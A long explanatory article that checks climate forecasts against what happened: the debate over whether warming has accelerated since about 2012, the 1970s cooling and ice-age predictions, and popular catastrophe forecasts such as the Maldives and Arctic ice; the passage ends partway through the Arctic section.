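In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C. These limits refer to long-term warming, which the IPCC defines as a 20-year average. NPR reported that a single month, November, passed both limits, and B.T. put it 0.05 °C above the upper one. Hausfather puts long-term warming at about 1.4 to 1.5 °C.

Averaging removes most of the noise. If single years vary by 0.1 °C, a 20-year average varies by only about 0.02 °C, or 0.04 °C if neighbouring years are correlated. If a temperature limit applied to single months, governments could breach it during one El Niño and comply again during the next La Niña with no change in emissions.

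The drawback of a 20-year average is that it describes the middle of its period, so nobody can calculate this year's value until 2036 without estimating the next ten years. Single months give an early but unreliable warning. The first month above 1 °C was March 1990, but the 20-year average did not reach that level until 2011. If recent rates continue, Hausfather expects the average to reach 1.5 °C between 2026 and 2029, and 2 °C between 2043 and 2047. These are extrapolations, so a change in emissions would move the later dates.

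### Whether warming has sped up

Scientists also disagree about whether the trend itself has changed. Hausfather (2026), in *How not to detect warming acceleration*, fitted a line with one bend to the average of six datasets. The best fit had the bend in 2012, with warming of 0.18 °C per decade before and 0.35 °C after (range 0.26 to 0.45). The question is whether noise could produce such a bend if warming were steady.

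Beaulieu and colleagues tested for changes in the warming trend using data up to 2023. They let the trend change in any year and required stronger evidence to make up for searching so many years. They found no statistically significant change after the 1970s. In the British dataset HadCRUT, warming seemed to speed up by 53% after 2012, from 0.19 to 0.29 °C per decade, but the rate would have had to reach 0.39 °C per decade to be statistically significant. When they deliberately ignored the correlation between years, they found several spurious changes in the same data. They did not rule out a real acceleration, because they estimated that a 35% change in the trend around 2010 would become detectable only in about 2035.

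In March 2026, *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* reached a different answer by reducing the noise. Foster and Rahmstorf repeated the test with data up to 2024 and also found no significant acceleration in the raw temperatures. They then estimated how much El Niño, volcanic eruptions and the sun had affected each month's temperature, and subtracted those effects. After this adjustment, all five datasets showed with more than 98% confidence that warming had sped up, and the change came in 2013 or 2014. Foster told Carbon Brief that researchers had already agreed the rate was higher than before, but that "we couldn't prove that statistically".

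The result depends on the adjustment. In *How robust is our accelerometer?*, Lenssen (2026) calls the methods generally sound but points out that the significance tests don't account for the uncertainty in the adjustment. Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge that some of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024 may remain in their data. Without those two years, only two of the five datasets pass the usual 95% threshold.

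Hausfather has since run the test on data up to 2025. For the raw temperatures he got a p-value of 0.06, meaning a steady trend would produce a bend this pronounced about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. When he estimated the trend and the natural influences together, the p-value fell below 0.001. Estimating them together answers part of Lenssen's objection, because the result then includes the uncertainty in the adjustment. Robert Lund, a statistician who worked on the 2024 study with Beaulieu, remained less sure in 2026 that warming had accelerated, Live Science reported.

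Warming now looks likely to have accelerated, but the size of the acceleration is much less certain. Foster and Rahmstorf fitted a line with a bend and got a current rate of 0.34 to 0.42 °C per decade, depending on the dataset. A smooth curve gave them only 0.25 to 0.29. They prefer the line because it agrees better with trends over ten-year windows. They calculated that the world would pass 1.5 °C before 2030 at the present rate. Newspapers reported this as a prediction, and Foster objected in a comment on Lenssen's article that it applied only if the pace of the last decade continued.

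Some claims of acceleration are weaker. A paper by Jin and Pu found a statistically significant doubling of the warming rate, from 0.20 °C per decade over 1971–2025 to 0.40 over 2011–2025. Sinclair (2026), who drew attention to the paper in *Big if True*, advised caution and cited Dessler's view that a firm answer might need 30 years of data. Hausfather agrees that warming has sped up but thinks the paper's test is faulty. Jin and Pu fitted two separate lines, and the later one starts 0.11 °C below the end of the earlier one, which makes it steeper. They also chose the dividing year that gave the largest and most significant contrast, apparently without correcting for having searched for it.

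To see how much this mattered, Hausfather generated 5,000 artificial temperature records that all warmed steadily at 0.20 °C per decade, with realistic noise. The procedure found a significant acceleration in 22 to 34% of them, while a sound test would find one in at most 5%. He notes that researchers made the same mistakes a decade earlier when they claimed a significant slowdown after 1998.

If 15 years were too few to establish the slowdown, 13 years of raw data are too few to establish an acceleration. The case for acceleration is stronger because it holds up after El Niño's effect is removed, and because there is a physical reason to expect it, since countries have cut the aerosol pollution that had been hiding some of the warming from greenhouse gases. According to RealClimate, current climate models already included falling aerosol emissions after 2014. Lenssen found that the average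 trend in those models rises from 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 in 2013–2025, although individual runs vary so much that the two sets of trends overlap. Observed temperatures are within the models' range, so an acceleration would not in itself mean that the models had failed.

### Falling aerosols or a strong El Niño

James Hansen, the former NASA scientist, thinks most researchers have underestimated both the effect of aerosols and the climate's sensitivity, meaning the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If aerosol cooling stayed roughly constant from 1970 to 2005, as is commonly assumed, then forcing grew by about 0.45 watts per square metre per decade, and the observed warming implies a sensitivity of about 3 °C.

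Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Media Hype. It's Not the El Nino!*, argue that aerosol cooling kept growing in those years. Pollution was spreading to Asia and to shipping routes over cleaner oceans, where extra particles have more effect on clouds. If so, forcing grew by only about 0.3 watts per decade, and the climate must be about one and a half times as sensitive to have warmed as much as it did. That gives a sensitivity of 4.5 °C, the middle of the 4 to 5 °C range that Hansen and colleagues favour. China then cleaned up its air and ships had to switch to low-sulphur fuel, so forcing began to grow at least twice as fast and warming accelerated.

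Hansen and colleagues' best evidence is that the Earth has absorbed noticeably more sunlight since 2010–2015 and that its energy imbalance is about twice what it was early in the century. But nobody measures the global forcing from aerosols directly, and they acknowledge that their account can only be confirmed indirectly.

Hausfather accepts that falling aerosol levels have contributed, but his central estimate of climate sensitivity is about 3.5 °C. He thinks a more modest acceleration plus a very strong El Niño could explain the recent heat. *Why Hansen may end up being right about 2026* (2026), which Skeptical Science reposted from Hausfather's site, sets out the disagreement. He and Hansen gave different forecasts for 2026, but both could turn out to be right because they used different datasets.

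Hansen and Hausfather expect almost the same temperature for 2027. In December 2025, Hansen predicted about 1.7 °C above the pre-industrial level. By the end of July 2026, Hausfather's central estimate was 1.70 °C, from a statistical model that uses the past trend, the state of El Niño and the year's temperatures so far. The model contains no assumption about aerosols or climate sensitivity. If 2027 reaches 1.7 °C, that will fit both explanations, so it won't be evidence for one over the other.

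One or two hot years can't settle which warming rate is right. In July, Hausfather told Sinclair that the current rate was about 0.26 to 0.28 °C per decade (some of his later fits are higher). Hansen's forecast assumes that the earlier rate of 0.18 has roughly doubled, to about 0.36. After two years, a planet warming at 0.36 would be only about 0.02 °C warmer than one warming at 0.27, while this El Niño alone may add 0.4 °C. By the formula for the standard error of a trend, telling those rates apart would take about 18 years of data if each year's noise were independent, or about 26 years if the noise in consecutive years had a correlation of 0.5.

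Hausfather expects the answer to come from measurements of the Earth's energy balance and from temperatures after the El Niño has faded. When Beaulieu's study appeared, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, pointed out that the planet's heating rate fluctuates less from year to year than its surface temperature. A growing imbalance alone would not be enough to identify the cause, since cleaner air and a strong response from clouds can both let in more sunlight. The two men's estimates lead to nearly the same forecast for 2027, but they differ by about 1 °C in the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

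## Checking the forecasts of a coming ice age

Climate scientists in the early 1970s had a few decades of falling temperatures, several possible causes and no good way to separate them. The current debate over whether warming is accelerating involves a similar problem. Some researchers in the 1970s expected smoke and dust to cool the planet further. Others calculated when slow changes in Earth's orbit would bring back the ice sheets. A smaller group, mostly writing since 2000, has predicted cooling from a less active sun. Lists of failed forecasts tend not to distinguish between these three kinds of prediction.

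### The mid-century cooling

In 1963 the US climatologist J. Murray Mitchell compiled temperatures from nearly 200 weather stations and found that the world had warmed from the 1880s until about 1940 and had cooled since. According to *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008), researchers widely accepted the cooling by the early 1970s but could not explain it. Papers of the time usually put the drop in global temperature at about 0.3 °C.

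*Massive Cover-up Exposed* (Richard, 2020), a post on a sceptics' blog, complains that NASA's current record shows almost none of this cooling, and blames the people who adjust the data. But Mitchell's stations were on land and mostly in the Northern Hemisphere, where the cooling was strongest. By 1976 two other researchers had found that Southern Hemisphere temperatures were rising. Any record that adds the Southern Hemisphere and the oceans will therefore show less cooling.

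Mitchell calculated in 1969 that a few volcanic eruptions explained about two-thirds of the northern cooling. Reid Bryson, a meteorologist at the University of Wisconsin, blamed people. On a flight across India in 1962, haze had hidden the ground from him, and he later showed colleagues a chart in which dust over the Caucasus rose along with Russian economic output. Both men were partly right. According to *Aerosols* (2026), a chapter in the American Institute of Physics' history of climate science, modelers in the 1990s attributed the northern cooling mainly to industrial haze and partly to volcanoes.

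Bryson's forecast was wrong. In 1976 he and a colleague calculated that a slight cooling was already under way, and they expected aerosol pollution to more than offset the warming from carbon dioxide because burning fuel emits both. But rain washes aerosols out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, while carbon dioxide builds up for centuries, so if factories emit the same amount every year, the haze stays about as thick and the warming from carbon dioxide increases. Aerosols could keep offsetting that warming only if emissions kept growing, and in the 1970s the industrial countries were passing clean-air laws. Hansen and colleagues estimated in 1981 that the planet had already warmed by 0.2 °C since the mid-1960s.

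### Rasool and Schneider's calculation

Science News' *Cooling climate 'consensus' of 1970s never was* points out that sceptics who cite a scientific paper for the ice age scare almost always cite the same one, from July 1971. In that paper, *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide and Aerosols*, Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider of a NASA institute in New York asked what large increases in carbon dioxide and in aerosols would each do to the global temperature. It was Schneider's first paper on climate.

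They represented the whole planet by one average column of air, cut into 60 layers half a kilometre thick, with cloud over half the surface. They calculated how much heat escaped to space, doubled the carbon dioxide, and raised the temperature until the same amount of heat escaped as before. A rise of only 0.8 °C was enough. Even eight times as much carbon dioxide warmed the planet by less than 2 °C, and they thought carbon dioxide was highly unlikely to increase that much for several thousand years.

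Rasool and Schneider admitted in their notes that 0.8 °C was less than a third of what Manabe and Wetherald had found in 1967. They had used lower figures for how strongly carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and a different treatment of the wavelengths that water vapour also absorbs. They had also made the whole lower atmosphere warm equally, whereas the 1967 model confined the warming to the lower part of that layer. They said they cared less about the number than about the shape of the curve, which flattens as carbon dioxide increases.

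For aerosols, they imagined a layer of haze just above the ground. Let $r$ be the fraction of sunlight that the haze scatters back to space, $t$ the fraction that it lets through, and $\alpha_s$ the fraction that the ground reflects, which they took to be 10%. Some light bounces between the ground and the haze several times before it escapes, and adding up all the bounces gives the reflectivity of the two together:

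$$\alpha_e = r + \frac{t^2\,\alpha_s}{1 - r\,\alpha_s}$$

If the haze scatters back 5% of the light and absorbs none, the reflectivity of a cloudless area rises from 10% to about 14%. If that happens over the cloudless half of the planet, the Earth loses roughly 7 watts of sunlight per square metre, whereas it gains about 4 watts per square metre from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The haze traps very little heat because the particles in the model are only about a tenth as opaque to infrared as to visible light, and they lie within a kilometre of the surface, where the air is nearly as warm as the ground.

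The last step was to guess how much haze there would be. Studies at the time suggested that the dust in the air had perhaps doubled in 60 years, and one projection was that humanity's "potential to pollute" would grow six- to eightfold in the next 50. If this made the global haze four times as thick, Rasool and Schneider calculated, the planet could cool by as much as 3.5 °C, and a few years of that would be enough to trigger an ice age. They end the paper by noting that nuclear power might have largely replaced fossil fuels by then.

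The forecast includes a quantity, a condition and a rough date (50 years in one place, "within the next century" in another). On probability, it says only that a fourfold increase in haze "cannot be ruled out". When the 50 years ended in 2021, the haze was nowhere near four times its 1971 thickness, so the right mark is "condition not met".

That mark is too generous, because the paper's physics was also wrong. Rasool and Schneider wrote that a 10% rise in carbon dioxide over the next 30 years might warm the planet by as little as 0.1 °C. By 2001 carbon dioxide had risen by about 14% and the planet had warmed by roughly half a degree. Other gases contributed to the warming, but 0.1 °C was still much too low, so the paper scores badly as a temperature projection.

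Other scientists soon attacked the assumption that haze lay mainly below the clouds and so brightened only the cloudless part of the Earth. Rasool and Schneider conceded in their reply, *Response* (1972), that their conclusions depended critically on such assumptions. Schneider later told *Science News* about two further problems. The thick haze covered only about a fifth of the planet, mostly around big cities, and methane, ozone and several industrial gases turned out to warm the planet in the same way as carbon dioxide.

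Schneider and Mass (1975), in *Volcanic Dust, Sunspots, and Temperature Trends*, scaled the effect of dust to measurements made after a 1963 volcanic eruption in Bali, and took their figures for carbon dioxide warming from a table based on the Manabe and Wetherald model. This time they found that carbon dioxide would dominate the temperature "soon after 1980". They do not mention the 1971 paper, but AIP treats the 1975 article as the correction to it. Santer and Ehrlich (2014), in *Stephen Schneider*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, quote Schneider calling his change of mind "a very proud event".

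Schneider and Mass published their correction in November 1975, when most people still believed that the planet was cooling. That August, the geochemist Wallace Broecker had predicted in *Climatic change* (1975) that the cooling would give way to pronounced warming "within a decade or so". He was right, although he relied partly on a natural cycle that has not held up. Neither paper was a response to rising temperatures, contrary to the 2004 claim by Patrick Michaels, a climatologist and prominent sceptic, that scientists switched from predicting cooling to predicting warming because the temperature had changed direction.

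### Earth's orbit and the next glacial period

The tilt of Earth's axis, the direction the axis points and the shape of Earth's orbit change in cycles of roughly 20,000 to 100,000 years. These changes affect how much sunlight reaches the far north in summer, though they barely affect how much the whole planet receives in a year. When the far north gets less summer sunlight, snow can survive from one winter to the next and build up into ice sheets.

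This old idea was out of favour until researchers could date past glaciations properly. In *Variations in the Earth's Orbit*, Hays, Imbrie and Shackleton (1976) found the orbital cycles in seabed cores from the southern Indian Ocean that recorded about 450,000 years of climate. They then used the relationship to project future climate, and concluded that the trend over the next several thousand years was "toward extensive Northern Hemisphere glaciation".

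They cautioned that the forecast left out human effects such as the burning of fossil fuels, and that it described only the long-term trend, because the orbit can't be used to predict swings lasting decades or centuries. At least one newspaper got this right. The Press' *Changes in orbit cause ice ages* (1976), a 210-word item from New Zealand, gave the period as 20,000 years and mentioned that human activity might change the outcome.

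Nobody could have noticed a cooling trend toward an ice age in a lifetime. Even if the planet cooled by 6 °C in 10,000 years, which would be quick for the start of a glacial period, the rate would be 0.006 °C per decade. The planet is currently warming about 45 times as fast.

Researchers still disagree about when the ice would have returned if people had not burned fossil fuels. Andrey Ganopolski and colleagues looked for the conditions that had started the last eight glacial periods (Potsdam Institute, *Human-made climate change may be suppressing the next ice age*, 2016). They found that ice sheets begin to grow when summer sunlight in the north drops below a threshold, and that this threshold is lower when there is more carbon dioxide in the air. Summer sunlight in the north is near a minimum today, but carbon dioxide before the industrial revolution was just high enough to keep the ice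 from growing. Even without fossil fuels, the planet would probably have stayed warm for another 50,000 years.

*Distinct roles for precession, obliquity, and eccentricity in Pleistocene 100-kyr glacial cycles* (Barker, Lisiecki and colleagues, 2025) gives a much earlier date. The team compared the shape of the climate record over the past 900,000 years with the shape of the orbital cycles, because absolute dates are hard to establish that far back. A decline in the tilt of Earth's axis seems to matter most for starting a glaciation, and the tilt is declining now. Barker told reporters that without fossil fuels "we would expect a glaciation to occur within the next 11,000 years" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Study reveals how Earth's orbit controls ice ages*).

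The 1976 forecast fits Barker's result better than Ganopolski's, so whether it was good science is uncertain. It hasn't missed and can't, because it applied only to a world without human influence. Ganopolski's group calculated that emissions of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon would delay the next glaciation by at least 100,000 years, and people have already emitted more than 700 billion.

### A quieter sun

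The 1975 paper that corrected Schneider's mistake also contained a forecast that failed. Schneider and Mass represented the sun using a Soviet result from about 20 balloon flights, which suggested that the sun was more than 2% dimmer when it had no spots. They combined this with someone else's extrapolation of sunspot numbers and got a very strong temperature minimum between 1976 and 1981. No such minimum came, and 1980 and 1981 were among the warmest years measured until then. Schneider and Mass had said that they were only working out the consequences of the Soviet result and could not vouch for it. One of the Soviet scientists had told them privately that he didn't believe the result mattered for climate.

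Satellites have measured the sun's output since 1978, and it varies by about 0.1% over the 11-year sunspot cycle. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, so a lasting drop of 0.1% would reduce that by about 0.24 watts. With a climate sensitivity of 3 °C, the planet would eventually cool by about 0.2 °C, which is less than it now warms in a decade.

People who forecast a new Little Ice Age think this understates the sun's effect on climate. Sunspots nearly disappeared between about 1645 and 1715, during one of the coldest parts of the Little Ice Age, and the sun may dim more in a long quiet spell than in the quiet years of an ordinary cycle. The sun might also affect clouds in ways that brightness measurements would miss. The hypothesis is reasonable, and several of its supporters have made it testable by giving dates.

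Theodor Landscheidt, a German judge and amateur climatologist, predicted in 2003 that the climate would be coldest around 2030 and that the cooling should show up long before then. Khabibullo Abdussamatov, an astronomer at Russia's Pulkovo Observatory, expected the cold period to begin in about 2014. Valentina Zharkova, a mathematician at Northumbria University, announced in 2015 that solar activity would fall by 60% in the 2030s. In 2020 she wrote that a "grand solar minimum" had begun and would last until 2053, cooling the planet by up to 1 °C.

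| Forecaster | Start of cooling | Coldest phase | Mark in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscheidt | Long before 2030 | Around 2030 | Start missed; coldest phase not yet due |
| Abdussamatov | About 2014 | About 2055–2060 | Start missed; coldest phase not yet due |
| Zharkova | 2020 | By 2053 | Start missed; coldest phase not yet due |

The predicted coldest phases are still in the future, so nobody can count them as misses yet. But given the warming so far, the planet would have to cool by more than a degree in about four years for Landscheidt's forecast to come true.

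The sun has also been more active than forecast. Solar cycle 25 began in December 2019, and Zharkova's model predicted that it would be about 20% weaker than cycle 24. It peaked in October 2024 with a smoothed sunspot number of about 161, compared with 116 for cycle 24, so it was nearly 40% stronger. (An official US panel's forecast of 115 was also far too low.) The temperature forecasts shouldn't be marked "condition not met" because of this, since the quiet sun was the main part of what these forecasters predicted. That label would be fair for a forecast that assumed an emissions scenario that didn't happen.

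Solar cycle 24 was a more direct test of whether a weaker sun cools the planet. It was the weakest cycle in about a century, and the planet kept warming through it, though the quiet sun may well have slowed the warming slightly. According to Skeptical Science, solar activity has declined since 1975 while temperatures have climbed.

In 2005 two solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev of the Institute of Solar-Terrestrial Physics in Irkutsk, Russia, bet James Annan, a British climate modeller working in Japan, $10,000 that the world would cool. They would win if the average global surface temperature was lower in 2012–2017 than in 1998–2003, according to the records of the US National Climatic Data Center.

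The terms were good because they named the quantity, the dates and the dataset, and even odds imply that each side thought it would probably win. Six-year averages also remove much of the noise. The midpoints are 14 years apart, so a trend of 0.18 °C per decade would separate the two averages by 0.25 °C. If single years vary by 0.1 °C and neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.5, chance would typically shift the difference by only about 0.09 °C. Starting the first period in the very hot year of 1998 helped the Russians, but the strong El Niño of 2015–2016 in the second period helped Annan.

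The later period turned out warmer by about a quarter of a degree. Annan won, and Mashnich and Bashkirtsev did not pay.

### What newspapers and the White House heard

In the 1970s, people outside the field read magazines and noticed the weather, but few read any of these papers. Satellites had shown snow and ice spreading across the Northern Hemisphere, the winters of 1972 and 1973 were severe in Asia and parts of North America, and droughts were causing famine in the Sahel.

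In December 1972 George Kukla of Columbia University and Robert Matthews of Brown University wrote to President Nixon about a conference on how the present warm period would end. They warned that a cooling worse than any in the history of civilisation might come very soon, and that cooling at the present pace could bring glacial temperatures in about a century. But at the global rate of 0.3 °C in 30 years, the necessary fall of 5 to 7 °C would take at least 500 years. Parts of the Arctic had been cooling by about 1 °C per decade, which would shorten the time to something closer to a century, but only for the Arctic.

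The letter is the best evidence that serious scientists did warn of an ice age on a human timescale, and defenders of climate science shouldn't dismiss it. But the government's own reviewers gave it little support. Peterson and colleagues classify the 1974 report of a federal committee on atmospheric sciences as pointing towards warming.

A 1974 CIA report, which Richard quotes, also supports the critics. According to the report, the leading British climatologist Hubert Lamb examined 27 forecasting methods, and 22 of them predicted cooling for the rest of the century. These forecasts covered a set period, and most of the methods were wrong.

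*Newsweek* published "The Cooling World", by Peter Gwynne, on 28 April 1975. The article described "ominous signs" in the weather and an "almost unanimous" view among meteorologists that the cooling would reduce harvests for the rest of the century. It also discussed melting the Arctic ice by spreading soot on it. But according to Peterson and colleagues, none of the four scientists Gwynne quoted by name predicted future temperatures. The article also said that experts disagreed about the cause and extent of the cooling. In 2014, Gwynne wrote that his story had reflected what some scientists thought at the time but had been incomplete, and that it gave no reason to doubt climate scientists now.

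Other coverage was mixed. In May 1975 a *New York Times* headline said that major cooling might be ahead, and three months later a story by the same reporter was headed "Warming trend seen in climate". In 1973 *Science Digest* told readers to brace themselves for another ice age "soon", but the article explained that this meant in 200 to 2,000 years, so anyone who read only the headline would have expected an ice age much earlier than the article forecast.

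Critics have attacked *Understanding Climatic Change*, a 1975 report from the US National Academy of Sciences. Two of them, Fred Singer and Dennis Avery, saw "hysterical fears" in its statement that there was a "finite possibility" of serious worldwide cooling. A finite possibility only means a probability greater than zero. Most of the report was a plea for a national research programme, on the grounds that nobody understood climate well enough to predict it.

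In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted a 1972 government report by the National Science Board as saying that the present warm period "should be drawing to an end", leading into the next glacial age. The quotation left out the words that followed, "some 20,000 years from now". It also left out the next sentence, in which the board called it possible, "or even likely", that people had already changed the climate enough to put it on a different path. Senator James Inhofe then repeated the shortened version in the Senate.

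### Counting the papers

Headlines and single quotations can't show what most scientists thought, so Peterson and colleagues counted papers. Two of them, Fleck and Connolley, had grown tired of the argument and compared answering it to whack-a-mole, with each side continually producing anecdotes.

For "The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus" (2008), Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck searched the archives of the American Meteorological Society, *Nature* and JSTOR for 1965 to 1979, using terms such as "global temperature", "global warming" and "global cooling", and then followed up references. They kept papers about climate change, or its causes, over periods of decades to a century, which left out the orbital forecasts. A paper didn't have to make a forecast to count. They classed it as warming if it estimated the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, and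 as cooling if it estimated the cooling from human aerosols. Papers that weighed both without choosing, or concluded that nobody knew enough, were classed as neutral.

| Class | Papers | Citations up to 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 7 | 325 |
| Neutral | 20 | 424 |
| Warming | 44 | 2,043 |

Rasool and Schneider's paper accounts for 144 of the 325 citations to cooling papers, and some of those 144 came from critics explaining its errors. Manabe and Wetherald's 1967 paper alone has 306 citations.

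The balance of papers changed over time. Up to the end of 1973, when worry about cooling was at its height, the list has 4 cooling papers, 6 neutral and 10 warming. From 1974 on, it has 3 cooling, 14 neutral and 34 warming. So scientists had not agreed on either cooling or warming in the early years, and critics are right that scientists in 1972 didn't know which way the climate would go.

Some of the classifications are debatable. Counting a paper on doubled carbon dioxide as a warming paper assumes that its authors expected the warming to outweigh any cooling, which they may not have said. Bryson's 1974 article is listed as neutral, although he was the best-known advocate of cooling. But even if every neutral paper were counted as cooling, warming papers would still outnumber cooling papers by 44 to 27.

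Richard argues that a survey of forecasts misses most of the scare, which he thinks was mainly about the cooling that had already happened and the damage it was doing. He collected 285 papers from 1960 to 1989 that he thinks contradict a consensus on warming, 220 of them from the years that Peterson's group covered. The group counted 44 warming papers, so he calculates a "global cooling consensus" of 83% (220 of 264 papers).

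He is right that scientists wrote a great deal about the recent cooling. But under his own headings, only 156 of the 285 papers are about cooling since 1940 or forecasts of more. The rest cover doubts about the effect of carbon dioxide, other causes of climate change, or how little anyone knew. One of his examples reports that armadillos were retreating from the northern Great Plains, which may be evidence of cold winters but isn't a forecast.

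In *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth*, a Skeptical Science reply to an earlier posting of the list, Kirtley (2018) found that three papers appeared twice. The list also included about a quarter of the papers in Peterson's survey, all counted as cooling, although Peterson had classed only five of them that way. Richard gave no search terms and added no warming papers, so his 83% has the same fault as a list of only failed forecasts.

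Papers are an imperfect guide to opinion. Richard cites a 1985 article by Stewart and Glantz, who thought one could argue that the "prevailing view" in the early 1970s was of a coming ice age. The article discussed a US National Defense University study that in 1977, just after a bitter winter in the eastern United States, asked 24 leading climatologists for their forecasts. As a group, they leaned towards slight warming. Thomas Peterson himself had remembered the decade much as Stewart and Glantz did. He told Science News that the count's result was "a surprise to us", because sceptics had repeated their version so often that he and his colleagues "misremembered the tenor of the times".

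## Checking the forecasts of early catastrophe from warming

Most of the famous warnings that warming would soon bring catastrophe came from one or two people in an interview, a speech or a commissioned study. Sceptics' articles often repeat five of them: a flooded highway in Manhattan, the Maldives under water, the end of snow in Britain, a Pentagon paper about sudden cooling, and an Arctic Ocean without summer ice. The forecasts about the Maldives, snow and Arctic ice did not come true. The claims about the highway and the Pentagon paper read differently in their original wording.

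### A flooded highway in Manhattan

In 1988 or 1989, at a window overlooking Broadway, the journalist Bob Reiss asked James Hansen how the greenhouse effect would change the scene below. Reiss recounted the answer in Salon's *Stormy weather* (2001), an interview about his book *The Coming Storm*. Hansen expected more traffic, tape on the windows because of high winds, and more police cars because crime rises with the heat. He also said the West Side Highway, which runs along the Hudson River, "will be under water". Reiss gave the period as 20 years in one answer and "20 or 30 years" in another, and mentioned no level of carbon dioxide. On that version, the forecast should have come true by 2019 at the latest, and it did not.

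Reiss later said that he had got the years wrong on the phone. According to Skeptical Science's *Examining Hansen's prediction about the West Side Highway*, his question in the book was about 40 years and a doubling of carbon dioxide, and both he and Hansen confirmed this in 2011. By then sceptics had made the remark famous, so the confirmation is weak evidence. The book is better evidence because Reiss worked from his notes and published it years before the dispute. In the book's version, the forecast is for 2028 and assumes about 560 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The concentration won't be that high by then, so the forecast's mark will be "condition not met".

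Hansen's forecast that the highway would be under water by 2028 would have failed even if carbon dioxide had doubled. In a 2023 comment, Dave Burton, a sceptic, put the road about ten feet (3 metres) above mean sea level and said the sea at Manhattan's southern tip had risen 6.7 inches (17 centimetres) since Hansen's conversation with Reiss. To cover the road permanently by 2028, the sea would have had to rise by about 7.5 centimetres a year for 40 years. Oceans and ice sheets respond too slowly for that. Hurricane Sandy did flood the highway in October 2012, and some commenters count this as a success for Hansen, but the water drained away after the storm. Reiss told Salon that Hansen still stood by everything he had said.

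### The Maldives

*Threat to Islands* (1988), The Canberra Times' four-sentence version of an Agence France-Presse report, opens with the forecast that the sea could completely cover the Maldives within 30 years, "according to authorities". The one official it names, the environmental affairs director Hussein Shihab, made a weaker claim. He expected the sea to rise by 20 to 30 centimetres in 20 to 40 years, and said this could be "catastrophic" for islands no more than a metre above the water. A rise of 30 centimetres would make floods much more common, but it would not cover land a metre high.

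Neither forecast was conditional. The sea rose roughly 10 centimetres in those 30 years and the islands are still there, so the opening forecast was wrong, as the Daily Caller News Foundation's *30 Years Ago Officials Predicted The Maldives Would Be Swallowed* points out. Shihab's forecast runs until 2028 and will almost certainly be wrong too. The report also mentioned a prediction that drinking water would run out by 1992, which might wipe out the country's 200,000 people sooner. Drinking water in the capital, Malé, now comes from desalinated seawater, and the country's population has passed 500,000.

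The officials had reason to be frightened. In a 1987 speech published by the Maldives President's Office, President Maumoon Abdul Gayoom described high swells that had struck the islands in April, June and September of that year. A third of Malé was under water at one point, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Maldives Faces Global Warming ‘Goliath’*. But swells are waves from distant storms, and they are little evidence of how fast the average sea level is rising. New Internationalist (1989) later printed the 30-year figure as fact, without attributing it to the authorities.

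The forecast also didn't account for people's efforts to protect the islands or for the natural processes that can build them up. According to the coastal researcher's account in *Small Island States*, the government began building breakwaters around Malé after the floods. It later built a higher artificial island nearby, which the Mail & Guardian covered. Waves can also build an island up by throwing broken coral onto the shore. In 2019 the geographer Virginie Duvat reviewed measurements of 709 atoll islands in the Pacific and Indian Oceans and found that about 89% had kept their area or grown in recent decades. This doesn't make the Maldives safe, because an island can keep its area and still become uninhabitable if salt water ruins its wells.

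Later warnings covered longer periods. Down To Earth's *Paradise submerged?*, from 1997, forecast that most of the islands would be submerged within 100 years. That period has not yet ended.

### British snow

David Viner's forecast that snowfall in Britain would soon become very rare was unconditional and badly wrong. Snow fell widely in the winters of 2009–10, 2010–11 and 2012–13, and in early 2018. December 2010 averaged about −1 °C, making it the UK's coldest December in a century of national records.

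Viner made a second forecast in the same article, which the lists leave out. He thought heavy snow would still return occasionally and would "probably cause chaos in 20 years time" because people would no longer be ready for it. This was roughly right, as the snow of 2018 closed schools and stranded drivers, though it was also easy to predict for Britain. He was right that snow would decline, and the Met Office finds that big snowfalls have generally become fewer and less severe since the 1960s. But he expected the decline to happen too quickly. He spoke after a run of mild winters, and the official UK climate scenarios published two years later projected the large reductions in snow for the 2080s.

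### A scenario for the Pentagon

In 2003 Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's internal think tank, commissioned the study *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications for United States National Security* from two consultants, Peter Schwartz and Doug Randall. In their scenario, a storm makes The Hague unlivable in 2007. Fresh water from melting ice and heavier rain then shuts down the Atlantic current that carries heat north, starting in 2010. Northern Europe cools by up to 6 °F (3.3 °C) and ends the decade with a climate like Siberia's.

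Schwartz and Randall modelled their scenario on a cold spell 8,200 years ago. They called it plausible, though "not the most likely", and said their purpose was to imagine the unthinkable. They also reported that the scientists they consulted found it extreme, because the effects would probably be smaller and confined to a few regions. In February 2004 *The Observer* presented the scenario as a secret warning to President Bush that Britain would be "Siberian" in less than 20 years.

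None of it happened. Europe has warmed, and more than half a million people live in The Hague. Instruments strung across the Atlantic since 2004 have measured an average flow of about 17 million cubic metres per second, with some weakening but no collapse. The newspaper's version is therefore a miss. The study itself shouldn't be scored, because its authors never said that the events would occur. They bear some blame for the confusion, since they described invented events in particular years as though they had happened.

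### How the Arctic got a date

Arctic sea ice shrinks every summer to a minimum in September. Researchers usually call the ocean "ice-free" when the ice covers less than 1 million square kilometres, because some thick ice is likely to survive north of Canada and Greenland for years after the rest has gone.

Wieslaw Maslowski, an oceanographer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, was the source of many of the early dates. In 2006 he told a seminar that the Arctic had lost a third of its ice volume between 1997 and 2002. He said summers could be ice-free "if this trend persists for another 10 years", according to ThinkProgress' *Arctic death spiral*. *New Study on Arctic Sea Ice* (Satterfield, 2007) reported that he showed projections at a conference in December 2007 in which the ice might vanish in less than ten years. He gave the BBC the year 2013 and said even that might be too conservative.

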